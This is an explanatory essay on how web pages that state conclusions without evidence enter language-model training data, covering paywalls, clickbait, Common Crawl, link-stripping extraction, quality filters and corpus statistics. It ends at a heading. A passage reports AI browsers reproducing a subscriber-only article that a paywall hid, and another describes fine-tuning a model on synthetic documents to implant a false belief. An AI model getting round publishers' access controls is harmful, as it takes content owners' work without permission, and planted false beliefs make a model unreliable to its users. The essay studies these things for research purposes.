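# What language models learn from web pages that state conclusions and leave out the evidence

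## Pages that state a conclusion without its evidence

A language model learns to write from very large amounts of text, most of which its developers take from the web. Some web pages present a finding together with the measurements behind it, but many give only the finding. Examples include the opening lines of a paywalled article, a headline in a list of search results, a product description, and a page written mainly to rank high on Google. A model that learns from many such pages might learn to state conclusions confidently without giving evidence. So far, most of the evidence on whether this happens is indirect.

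The Atlantic published *AI Is Getting Scary Good at Making Predictions* in February 2026, and the blog beSpacific reposted its headline and opening lines. Those lines describe ancients who told kings which stars would appear at nightfall, people who tell commodities traders about next month's weather, and forecasters who compete in tournaments. They include no score for any AI system and no comparison with a human forecaster, so someone who reads only the repost has nothing to check the headline's claim against.

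StudyFinds' *Why Working From Home May Be Much Worse For Your Health* (2026) covers research led by Kristin Suorsa of the University of Turku. The headline suggests a finding about illness, but the page's one-line description of the study is much narrower. It says that among 97 hybrid workers, remote workdays added 44 minutes of sitting and cut nearly an hour of movement. These figures describe how people spent the day, and getting from them to "much worse for your health" takes a further argument. A model trained on the headline alone cannot learn the sample size or how far the headline's conclusion goes beyond what the researchers measured.

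*Claim-only text* here means text that states a conclusion but not the evidence for it. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), which examines claims in computer science papers, uses a workable test for evidence. A claim is "supported" if the reported results and facts establish it at the strength and scope stated, and "overstated" if they establish only something weaker or narrower. Repeating the authors' own judgment does not count as evidence for it, so a page that makes the same point five times in different words is still claim-only. By this test, the StudyFinds headline is probably overstated when compared with its own description line, even with the "may" in it.

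### How the evidence goes missing

Sometimes publishers hold back the evidence because they sell it. A *paywall teaser* is the headline and opening lines that a non-subscriber sees before the site blocks the rest. Because news stories tend to put the main point first, a teaser often includes the claim without its support. *When Less Is Enough* (2026) tested how much of an article a model needs to write its headline. Across 504 Bengali news articles, the first three paragraphs held most of the important content in a little under half the length. The study covered only one language and one task, and many teasers are shorter than three paragraphs. Some paywalls remove the claim too. The stored text of a members-only picture feature in The Scientist contains only a source credit and a membership offer.

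In other cases the author supplied the evidence and software removed it. Most training text is plain text that a program has extracted from a web page, and extraction usually drops the links. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that sorts web pages into 24 formats, and the instructions for its labelling model include a note that hyperlinks are not visible and must be deduced. A blog post that linked every claim to a source can therefore reach a language model as a series of claims without sources. Text can also be cut off partway through. A page on the aggregator FeedBagel contains the opening of an article in which The Economist used AI to check its past forecasts, and one of the quotations ends before the predicted price, at "In 1999 we said oil could fall to".

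Other pages never had any evidence. People write *SEO pages* (search engine optimisation) mainly to rank in search engines, and the crudest just repeat likely search terms. Some affiliate reviews, which earn the writer a commission when a reader buys, recommend products the writer has never handled.

The formats that Wettig and colleagues defined loosely match these causes. "Truncated" covers paywalled and cut-off pages, and "Spam / Ads" covers keyword stuffing. But "Truncated" also includes video descriptions and image galleries, while a page of several cut-off snippets is labelled "Content Listing", along with sitemaps and product catalogues. The scheme has no format for claims without evidence, so any estimate of claim-only text based on these labels will be rough.

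### What clickbait leaves out

Researchers have studied clickbait more closely than any other form of withholding. Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025), in *Te Ahorré Un Click* (Spanish for "I saved you a click"), define it as a technique for writing headlines and teasers that deliberately omit part of the information to raise curiosity and win a click. The idea goes back to the psychologist George Loewenstein's 1994 information-gap theory, which holds that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they would like to know, most of all when they already know something about the subject. *How Curiosity can be modeled for a Clickbait Detector* (2018) applies the theory to headlines. A question or a promise of new information increases how much the reader wants to know, which opens the gap.

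Writers can withhold information from a headline in several ways. One is forward reference, where a word in the headline points to something that only the article reveals. *Tabloids in the Era of Social Media* (2017) gives the example "This Twitter User Says She Was Suspended After Criticising Taylor Swift", in which "this" stands for a name given only in the article body. Another is to use a strong adjective without explaining it, as in a headline from the Spanish-language dataset about a "spectacular" space hurricane.

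Under this definition, clickbait is different from sensationalism. Mordecki and colleagues do not count a headline about a crocodile that ate two sharks on an Australian beach, because it omits nothing important. Whether a headline is clickbait can also depend on context. "A golfer tested positive for coronavirus" was complete news in June 2020, when it was the first case on the tour. "A Real Madrid player tested positive" was clickbait in November of that year, because matches by then went ahead anyway and the only real news was which player would miss one. Using these specific criteria, three annotators labelled 3,500 tweets from 18 well-known news outlets and reached an agreement of 0.825 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement on earlier clickbait datasets had ranged from 0.36 to 0.73.

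Clickbait and text that states a claim without evidence overlap only partly. One headline in the dataset offers the price of Argentina's unofficial dollar "today, Friday, February 26, 2021", but only the article gives the figure, 145 pesos. A model trained on the headline alone misses the claim as well as the evidence, so there is no claim for it to become overconfident in. The crocodile headline isn't clickbait, but on its own it states a claim without support. Dropping disreputable sites from training data will not get rid of clickbait either. The sample came from mainstream and mostly reputable outlets, and Mordecki and colleagues criticise older datasets for assuming that anything from a reputable outlet must be free of clickbait.

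There is some evidence that a model judges an event differently when it reads the article along with the headline. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), which includes an audit of 63,926 Chinese headlines, found that framing skews a model's judgment of how severe an event is, and that adding the article body substantially reduces this bias. The finding applies to models that are already trained. It doesn't show what a model would retain from training on thousands of headlines without their articles.

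### Unsupported does not mean false

An encyclopedia entry gives the boiling point of ethanol without describing the experiment that measured it, and school textbooks state facts this way on nearly every page. Wettig and colleagues define a "Knowledge Article" as a page written in a neutral style that comes from a moderated platform such as Wikipedia or from a reputable source. The page doesn't have to include any evidence. Text that states claims without evidence therefore includes some of the most reliable writing on the web as well as some of the worst. If models do learn from such text to assert things without support, they learn it partly from encyclopedias. A filter that removed every unsupported statement would also remove a great deal of accurate information.

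The wording of a bare claim is also very weak evidence of whether it is true. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) pairs each of 6,962 true claims about medical trial results with a false claim that differs only in the direction of the effect. One true claim is that vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared with placebo, and its false counterpart states the opposite effect. A reader needs the evidence from the trial to know which is right, and text that states only the claim leaves that evidence out.

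In research on automatic fact-checking, a model "trained only on claims" is a classifier that labels claims true or false without seeing any evidence. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) uses such models to look for wording in test questions that gives away the answer. That is a different subject from what a general-purpose model learns from web text.

### From web page to chatbot

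Most open collections of training text start from *Common Crawl*, a free public archive of web pages that a small California nonprofit has run since 2008. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the text for GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT. The archive held over 9.5 petabytes in 2024, though its staff stress that it is neither the whole web nor a representative sample. Before training on it, developers remove duplicates, unwanted languages and pages with blacklisted words. Many also use a *quality filter*, a rule or a small classifier that decides which pages stay. One common rule keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark, which removes menus but would also delete most rows of a results table.

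Models read text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, the first and by far the largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of the corpus, and training adjusts it when the prediction is wrong. This produces a *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Post-training* uses example conversations, human ratings of answers and other rewards to turn the base model into an assistant.

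Claim-only text could affect three traits of the finished assistant. One is how confident its wording is. Another is *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy: a well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time on the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort N answers into groups B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

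ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

A model that gives 90% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right has an ECE of 0.3. Zero is perfect.

A model's wording may not show how likely its answer is to be right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) sorted models' answers by the hedge each contained. A Qwen model's hedges were informative. It was right 79.9% of the time when it wrote that it was confident or certain, 41.7% with "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3% with "not sure" or "possibly". But 67% of its answers had no hedge, and only 58.7% of those were right. A Llama model left out the hedge in 29% of its answers. In the clinical study, researchers could recover the strength of the medical evidence for a claim from a model's internal activity, but not from the grades the model stated.

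The remaining trait is citing, meaning whether a model gives sources for its claims and whether those sources support them. The worry is that if extraction strips the links from most pages, the model gets few examples of a claim attached to its source.

Claim-only text can shape any of these traits only if a good deal of it gets past the filters and the model learns something from it in pretraining besides facts, such as a habit of asserting things flatly. That habit then has to persist through post-training, which has its own biases. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes evidence that reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training, give higher scores to plain statements than to hedged ones. An overconfident assistant could therefore have learned its manner from the web, the reward model or both, and its answers alone are not enough to tell which.

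### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test would pretrain two models, one on a large set of documents that contain both claims and evidence, and the other on the same documents with only the evidence removed. Researchers would add unrelated text to the second set to match the length of the first, so that the amount of training couldn't explain any difference between the models. They would give both models the same post-training and compare their wording, calibration and citations before and after it. Some test questions should cover subjects that the altered documents never touch, to show whether the effect spreads into a general habit.

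Searches of the preprint literature from 2025 and 2026 turn up no study that does this. Several come near it.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest study on calibration, *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*. They *fine-tuned* a small Llama 2 model (trained it further on a narrower set of examples) for each of 18 tasks. One version learned from questions and answers alone, and the other from the same questions and answers with a written rationale in between. On the five tasks where calibration gained most, mainly arithmetic problems, expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.506 without rationales and 0.059 with them. The model's ECE when answering directly was 0.122 before any fine-tuning, so training on bare answers made calibration far worse.

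This is weaker support for the worry than it appears, because the model that trained on rationales also wrote one out before each test answer. It may have been better calibrated because it worked through the problem on the spot, not because reading reasons had taught it anything about confidence. The gains in calibration also tracked the gains in accuracy almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97), and rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks. In addition, a worked solution to an arithmetic problem differs from the evidence behind a news story. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar comparison on models that rate the quality of text, also with mixed results. For one training set of chatbot conversations, adding explanations reduced the average error in rating naturalness on five of seven test sets and increased it on two.

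*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work on what models come to believe. The researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on tens of thousands of synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that cakes bake at 450°F. "Belief" here means that the model uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. Removing every affiliation and marker of credibility from the documents made no difference to how strongly the model believed the false claim, but replacing technical language with lay language weakened the belief somewhat. These results suggest that the apparent source of a claim has little effect on whether a model believes it, at least in this setting. They don't show that evidence has no effect, because the documents still came from a detailed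 background story with corroborating reasoning, which the researchers did not remove.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that external confirmation of the training claims is what makes a model's output factual. Models trained on claims they already rated as true produced more factual text than models trained on claims confirmed by external documents, even though the first set of claims contained more errors. However, the study varied which claims went into training and did not test whether placing the evidence next to them mattered.

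Researchers could properly test the effect of leaving out evidence by adapting the procedure in *Rewriting History* (2025), which involves adding documents to a pretraining corpus or removing them, retraining the model, and checking which facts it learns. Adding documents relevant to a fact generally helped the model learn it, and removing them generally hindered it, with exceptions in both directions. Researchers would have to edit within each document, deleting the evidence and leaving the claim in place.

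## How paywalled and cut-off pages become training text

A paywalled article can reach a language model as a claim without its evidence or as a complete report, depending largely on how the publisher's website blocks non-subscribers. Websites use two main methods, which look much the same to a reader.

With a *server-side paywall*, the publisher's server checks for a subscription before it sends the article, so a non-subscriber's browser receives only the teaser. With a *script-based paywall*, the server sends everyone the whole article, along with a script that runs in the browser and hides the text from non-subscribers. The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg use server-side paywalls, while MIT Technology Review, National Geographic and the Philadelphia Inquirer use script-based ones, according to *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025) in the Columbia Journalism Review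 (CJR). CJR's reporters asked two AI browsers, which have a built-in model that can read pages and act on them, for the full text of a 9,000-word subscriber-only article in MIT Technology Review. Both produced it, because the text was already on the page behind the pop-up.

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, does not run paywall scripts, so it stores the full article from a site with a script-based paywall. It stores only the teaser if the paywall is server-side. Non-subscribers therefore can't reliably tell from what they see how much of an article the archive holds. Publishers have a commercial reason to send the full text even to non-subscribers. As Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl* points out, this lets search engines' crawlers read the whole article.

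Skipping scripts can also lose text, since some sites send a nearly empty page and use scripts to fill it in. Bournonville, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Babbar26 main × genre*, annotated 1,284 pages from a web crawl and discarded 151 as unusable because scripts had not run, pop-ups blocked the page or the text was indecipherable. They don't say how many pages had each problem. Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, examined a more carefully selected collection of 2,008 pages and found only 23 with no content until a script ran. An empty page is less of a worry here than a teaser because it contains no claims.

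### The Atlantic's investigation of Common Crawl

In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl had given AI companies a way around the paywalls on news sites. The passage that Pixel Envy quotes attributes this to script-based paywalls. Reisner searched the archives and estimated that they contain millions of articles from news organisations, including The Economist, The New York Times, The New Yorker, the Los Angeles Times and The Atlantic itself. He also lists the Wall Street Journal, which is odd if the Journal has a server-side paywall, as CJR reports. The Journal may have changed its paywall at some point, or the archived articles may have been free to read.

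Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), writing that CCBot does not log in to websites, go "behind paywalls" or use any method designed to evade access restrictions. The post does not discuss script-based paywalls or give its own count. Reisner agrees that the crawler doesn't log in. Much of the disagreement is over whether collecting text that a server sends to every visitor counts as going behind a paywall. The answer matters for copyright but not for what a model learns, because a model can train on the full text if it is in the files.

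They also disagree about removal. Reisner found that none of the archive's content files appeared to have changed since 2016, according to a summary by the marketing news site PPC Land. Yet Common Crawl's attorney had told a Danish publishers' group in December 2024 that about half of its members' content was gone. Skrenta explains that nobody can edit the archive files after publication without breaking them. Common Crawl instead leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. A developer may therefore still get the full articles from an old crawl but may get nothing from the same publishers in recent ones. Tobitt (2026) reported in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that a trade body for large US digital publishers demanded in June 2026 that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and delete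 what it already has.

Millions of articles are a small part of an archive that grows by one to four billion pages with each crawl. In the method notes to *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Pew Research Center cautions that its own sample is affected because sites with paywalls or logins are "likely underrepresented" in Common Crawl, though it did not measure this. The caution is compatible with Reisner's finding, since the archive could hold millions of full articles and still miss most of what paywalled sites publish.

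*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) estimates that sites with a paywall or usage limit supplied 4.1% of the tokens in C4, 4.9% in RefinedWeb and 10.8% in Dolma, three open training corpora. The estimates are based on human labels for thousands of the corpora's source websites. Only 1.6% of randomly chosen sites had a paywall, compared with 24.6% of the 2,000 largest sources, so paywalled sites contribute far more text than their number suggests. But the labels apply to whole sites, so the estimates can't separate a newspaper's free stories, complete paywalled articles and teasers.

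### Which publishers keep crawlers out

A publisher can also ask crawlers to stay away altogether, usually by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl and the largest AI companies have generally respected these files, according to earlier research cited in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025).

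News sites were quick to restrict crawling once AI companies announced their crawlers. Longpre and colleagues found that, among the largest sources in the three corpora, fully restricted sites accounted for nearly 45% of news tokens by April 2024, up from 3% a year earlier. Across the complete corpora, fully restricted sites of all types accounted for only 5% to 7% of tokens. These numbers somewhat overstate what Common Crawl lost, because the researchers counted a site as restricted if it shut out any one of several AI or archiving organisations. In the largest C4 sources, restrictions on OpenAI covered 25.9% of tokens, compared with 13.3% for Common Crawl.

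News outlets rated as accurate or politically neutral are more likely than others to block OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for accuracy and political leaning. Among outlets with a high rating for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those with a mixed rating and 3.7% of those with a low one. It was also blocked by 58.0% of neutral outlets, 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning outlets. The breakdown doesn't cover CCBot, but across the million most visited websites, GPTBot and CCBot are blocked at similar rates (10.6% and 9.5%).

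Few shopping sites block crawlers (4.0% block GPTBot). If crawlers continue to follow robots.txt, future crawls will contain a smaller share of careful news reporting and a larger share of product pages, which often make claims with little evidence. Outlets with low factual ratings probably show less of their evidence, though a high rating doesn't guarantee that an outlet shows it.

There are early signs of such a shift in FineWeb, a widely used English corpus that the company Hugging Face built from Common Crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that sources with a high factual rating supplied 0.46% of its tokens in the first 2020 release and 0.26% in 2025. Other changes to the crawl could have contributed, and the share was tiny to begin with. They also looked for a fall in educational quality but found a small rise. The proportion of text that passed the threshold of Hugging Face's classifier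 for educational pages averaged 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% afterwards. That classifier rates how educational a page is, not whether it supports its claims.

Blocking might raise the ratio of teasers to full articles. The Atlantic is among the publishers that have sent Common Crawl legal requests. A crawler that skips The Atlantic's site can still collect the headline and opening lines of its forecasting article from beSpacific, a blog that reposted them. The archive would then contain the claim without the article that supports it. None of these studies measured how often this happens.

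Blocking does not affect pages that crawlers have already collected. More than 20% of the tokens FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, collected before 2024 came from pages whose sites now block Common Crawl from them. Some publishers that block other AI crawlers, including the Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde, also allow OpenAI's under licensing deals. A company with a licence may be able to train on complete articles that developers of open models see only in part or not at all.

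### Paywalled books

Models may also have learned paywalled text from sources other than the public web. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested OpenAI models on 34 books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media. The publisher gives away the first 1,500 characters of each chapter and all of chapters one and four, and charges for the rest. Each book therefore contains free and paywalled text by the same author on the same subject.

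The test is a multiple-choice quiz in which the model sees a passage of about 120 words from a book alongside three paraphrases by another AI model, and has to pick the original. The researchers repeated each question with the four options in all 24 possible orders, so a preference for answer A could not affect the result. A model trained on a book should pick the original more often. However, a capable model can often recognise human writing it has never seen. GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time even on books published after its training data ended.

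For this reason, the researchers compared older books, which the models could have trained on, with newer ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen older book gets a higher average quiz score than a randomly chosen newer one. A value of 0.5 means the model shows no sign of recognising the older books, and 1 means every older book scores above every newer one.

| Model | AUROC, free previews | AUROC, paywalled text |
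|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.54 |

Rosenblat and colleagues warn against attributing the gap in the top row, where GPT-4o scored higher on paywalled text than on previews, to the paywall. Previews consist mostly of chapter openings, with stock phrases like "in this chapter", so they also differ from body text in style. When they compared the last free passage before each paywall with the first paid passage after it, GPT-4o scored 0.80 on the free text and 0.74 on the paid text. It scored 0.57 on chapter four, which is free, and 0.67 on the paid chapters on either side of it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

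The finding that GPT-4o recognised paywalled text from older books is better supported, but it is still uncertain because the comparison used only five newer books and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. Two of those five were partly available online before the training cutoff, which would make the estimate of recognition too low. But Tim O'Reilly, one of the researchers, is chief executive of the company that sells the books, and the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work.

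Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the text would have entered the training data. All of the books were in LibGen, a pirate library, and shorter extracts could have come from quotations on the web or from users who pasted them into a chat. A model trained on many previews may also have been trained on the full texts, so counting the previews in a public crawl could overstate how often a commercial model was trained on a claim without its evidence.

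### Long files cut short

Common Crawl stores only the beginning of a very large file. According to an erratum accompanying Skrenta's post, the size limit handles endless data streams such as internet radio. The limit was 1 MiB, or about a million bytes, until March 2025, when Common Crawl raised it to 5 MiB. Under the old limit, Common Crawl cut off 2.2% of HTML pages and 25.7% of PDFs. Under the new one, it cuts off 0.04% of HTML pages and 6.8% of PDFs.

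Those percentages count files, and long files contain most of the words. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026), a Common Crawl Foundation study, measured the loss in text. It used 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl that other researchers had downloaded again in full from the original websites. The 1 MiB cap had truncated 23% of the documents, which held 63% of the collection's text. A 5 MiB cap would still have truncated 6% of the documents, which held 30% of the text.

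The cap usually leaves no usable text from a long report, not even the opening summary, which without the results would be claim-only text in its purest form. A PDF reader relies on a table that lists where each page's contents are stored, and in a cut file that table is often missing. PDFium, the PDF engine in Google's Chromium browser, could not open 97% of the cut files. Another program, PyMuPDF, rebuilds the missing table and opened 99% of them, but 72% then yielded no text because the contents of the pages lay beyond the cut. PDFium recovered 1.4% of the text in the cut documents and PyMuPDF 11.4%. Overall, software that works only from the crawl could not recover between 55% and 62% of the collection's text.

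So the cap mostly removes long documents outright and turns only a minority into fragments. This can still bias the archive towards claims without evidence. A 200-page evaluation of a medical programme may be removed while the press release about it, a short web page, is kept whole. Foppiano did not test for this, but did find that documents made with TeX, a typesetting system popular among scientists and mathematicians, made up 1.7% of the files and 4.1% of the text, so a cap on file size probably affects them out of proportion to their number.

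Developers can recover some cut-off documents by downloading the originals again. The team that built FinePDFs, a large corpus of PDF text, recovered 53.5% of its cut-off files this way. Documents that were crawled in full may still lose their endings when developers pack them into fixed-length training sequences.

### What text extraction removes

A page that Common Crawl has stored in full still has to be converted to plain text. The archive keeps each page as HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display, and also offers a text-only version. A link in HTML contains both the words a reader sees and the address they lead to. Suppose a blogger writes that remote workdays add 44 minutes of sitting, "according to a Finnish study", and links the last three words to the paper. Extraction keeps the sentence but drops the address, so the training text contains a citation phrase with nothing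 to show which study it refers to.

Whether a link's address reaches the training text can depend on a default setting that no one considered. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) documents that the FineWeb team extracted its text from HTML with a program called trafilatura and did not specify an output format, so the program used its default, plain text. Meta, by contrast, deliberately removed all Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold type and links, from the training data for its Llama 3 models after concluding that it harmed models trained mainly on web text. The largest book collection in open training data went through a converter that keeps links and their addresses by default.

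Wikipedia is one of the better-sourced sites on the web, but its text can lose its links too. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) describes a procedure for Wikipedia and its sister projects in South Slavic languages that keeps only the visible words of each link. The procedure deletes image links entirely, so charts disappear. It also turns tables into running text, which may keep the numbers without clearly showing which row and column they belonged to.

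Extraction often handles tables worse on other websites. *AICC* (2025) reports that it frequently corrupts or loses them, along with formulas and blocks of code. Tables often hold a report's evidence, so an extractor that drops the table but keeps the sentence "as the table shows, the treatment worked" leaves the claim without its support. To prevent such losses, *AICC* uses a small language model that extracts a page's main content and preserves its tables. It reports that models trained on the resulting text improved in every category of task tested. Newer methods of converting PDFs, which use models that can read page images, also tend to keep a document's structure. Recent corpora may therefore contain more intact tables than older ones.

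Footnotes and reference lists can be lost in a different way, when extractors try to separate a page's main content from *boilerplate* such as menus, advertisements and footers. This process discards much of the page. In the collection from Bournonville and colleagues, the main content averaged about 11,800 characters out of 59,000 for the full page. Their annotation guide excludes comments, sidebars and links from an article's main content. A list of sources at the bottom of a page can closely resemble a block of links, so software that follows similar rules may delete it.

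Standard tests of extraction wouldn't reveal most of this. Foley compared 13 extractors, scoring from 0 to 1 how closely their output matched the words of each page's main content. Trafilatura scored 0.92 on articles but only 0.56 on product pages, where some sites keep the product details in a separate block of data that most extractors ignore. The test's reference texts contain no formatting or links, so an extractor can score 1 on an article even if it deletes the address of every source the article cites.

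## How much of a training corpus is such text, before and after filtering

None of the large public projects that label web text has a category for claim-only text, so estimates of its share of a training corpus have to rely on labels designed for other purposes. It makes up about 1% of tokens under the narrowest definition and about a quarter under a broader one. Quality filters reduce both figures, although they don't check whether a page supports its claims.

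### Counting pages by format

The best available counts come from Wettig and colleagues, who sorted every page in a 200-billion-token corpus into one of their 24 formats. They then measured how two widely used quality filters change the mix of formats. The FineWeb-Edu filter scores pages for educational value, and DCLM-fasttext scores them for resemblance to a set of reference texts. With each filter, they kept the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens, about 15% of the corpus. The table gives the share of tokens in the five formats most likely to contain claim-only text.

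| Format | Corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Spam / Ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Listicle | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Product Page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Content Listing | 7.9% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| All five | 25.6% | 13.2% | 9.1% |

The first column describes the text left after initial filtering, not the raw crawl. Wettig and colleagues started with 1.6 trillion tokens and removed about 88% of that text with simple filtering rules and deduplication before they labelled the rest.

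The narrow estimate counts only truncated pages, where a claim has most obviously lost its support. These pages make up 0.9% of the corpus, or 1.8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 10% of their text, only somewhat less than the 15% it keeps of all text. DCLM-fasttext also keeps 15% of all text, but about 4% of the text on truncated pages. FineWeb-Edu keeps more than 60% of the text in knowledge articles, such as Wikipedia entries.

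The broad estimate is too high because it counts all the text in all five formats. A product page may include laboratory results, a "top 10" list may explain each choice, and a sitemap contains hardly any claims. If half of the text in the four broader formats were claim-only, the total would be about 13% of the corpus. Half is only an illustrative figure. Wettig and colleagues did not check pages for evidence, so the real fraction could be much higher or lower.

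The share of such text could also be higher than 25.6%, because people make unsupported claims in blogs, comments, press releases and news stories too. The two filters treat these formats very differently.

| Format | Corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment Section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| News Article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
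| News (Org.), such as press releases | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Nonfiction Writing | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge Article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic Writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

Adding blogs and comment sections to the first five formats brings the total to 56.8% of the corpus before filtering, 33.8% after FineWeb-Edu and 47.5% after DCLM-fasttext. DCLM-fasttext cuts the suspect share by nearly two-thirds when only the first five formats are counted, but by about a sixth on this wider count, because it replaces product pages and listings with conversations between people. How much filtering helps therefore depends heavily on whether an unsupported opinion in a comment thread counts as the same problem as an unsupported product claim.

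FineWeb-Edu more than triples the share of academic writing, which usually presents its evidence, although this category also includes standalone abstracts. It increases the share of knowledge articles even more. Those articles need not include evidence, so a corpus can become more accurate without containing much more evidence.

### What the 0.9% figure measures

The "Truncated" category is loosely defined. It includes video descriptions and image galleries, which raises the figure, and leaves out pages made up of several snippets, which lowers it. The labelling model also had to choose a single format for each page, so it may have labelled paywalled news stories "News Article", particularly if the visible text stopped at the end of a sentence.

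Labelling errors matter more for a rare format than for a common one. Wettig and colleagues had a very large Llama model label a sample of pages, then trained a much smaller model to imitate it across the whole corpus. On test pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the small one chose the same format 91.8% of the time overall and 80.5% of the time in its worst format. If the small model wrongly marked one in every 200 of the other pages as truncated, and those pages were of average length, these mistakes would make up more than half of the 0.9% labelled as truncated.

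The figure also counts tokens, and truncated pages are probably short. If t is their share of tokens and r is their average length as a fraction of other pages' average length, their share of pages is:

page share = (t / r) / (t / r + 1 − t)

With t at 0.9% and r at one fifth, that gives 4.3% of pages. Wettig and colleagues did not report r, so the table below shows the result for three guesses, all assuming that filtering does not change r.

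| Length of truncated pages relative to others | Corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| A fifth | 4.3% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| A tenth | 8.3% | 5.7% | 2.0% |

A rough check suggests that a fifth is not extreme. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) describes another corpus built from Common Crawl, with 24 trillion tokens in 23.6 billion pages, or about 1,000 tokens per page. A page a fifth as long would have about 200 tokens, or around 150 words, and many paywall teasers are shorter than that.

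A type of text's share of training is better measured in tokens than in pages, but page counts are more useful for estimating how often a model is trained on a document that makes a claim without giving evidence.

### Running a teaser through the rules

Before using a classifier, most developers apply simple rules about length, punctuation and repetition. An invented teaser shows how such a page can get through them:

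> Four-Day Week Makes Staff More Productive, Major Trial Finds
>
> Companies that cut a day from the working week got more done, according to the largest trial of its kind.
>
> Managers who had expected output to fall said they were astonished by the results, and most plan to keep the shorter week.
>
> Several economists now say that other countries should follow the example.
>
> The researchers measured productivity by…
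>
> Subscribe to continue reading

The page has 71 words on six lines, and the paywall comes down just as the evidence begins.

C4 keeps only lines that end in punctuation, so it removes the headline and the subscription notice. The half-sentence ends in an ellipsis, so it stays if the software treats that as a full stop. If it is removed too, three complete sentences remain, and nothing in them shows that the article was cut off. C4 also sets a minimum number of sentences, which many teasers would fail to meet. But if a teaser does meet it, the punctuation rule turns an obviously incomplete page into what looks like a short, finished and confident news item.

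DeepMind's filtering rules for its Gopher model drop a page if it has fewer than 50 words or if more than 30% of its lines end in an ellipsis. The teaser passes both tests, and only one line in six ends in an ellipsis. The ellipsis rule is better at catching pages of search results or news listings, where the snippet under every headline trails off.

Hojel and colleagues publish all their rules, and took some of the starting values from Gopher's. Their filter rejects pages with fewer than 50 words, pages that repeat the same phrases too often, and pages where more than 95% of the words are distinct. About 80% of the teaser's words are distinct, so it passes that last rule too. The documentation for the dataset, Essential AI's *Essential-Web*, lists the fraction of lines ending in an ellipsis as a signal recorded for each page, but the published rules don't use it.

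Whether a page passes can also depend on the order of the filtering steps. Without the sentence about economists, the teaser would have 60 words and pass a 50-word minimum. But if a developer applied the punctuation rule first, only 42 words would remain and the page would fail.

The quality rules account for a modest part of the overall reduction. Hojel and colleagues started with 248.4 billion crawled documents. Removing duplicates left 70.5 billion, keeping only English left 34.8 billion, and the quality rules then removed about a third of those. None of the rules depends on what a page says, so a well-punctuated press release passes as easily as the study it announces.

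Developers may also come to rely less on such rules. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026), which presents a family of small models for labelling web pages, cites the FineWeb team's finding that some of C4's rules made the resulting models worse. It also cites the team behind Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's large web corpus, which found that standard rules removed 18% of high-quality tokens and that models improved when high-scoring pages were exempt from the rules. If other developers exempt such pages too, whether a teaser gets into the corpus will depend almost entirely on the classifier's score.

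### What the two classifiers reward

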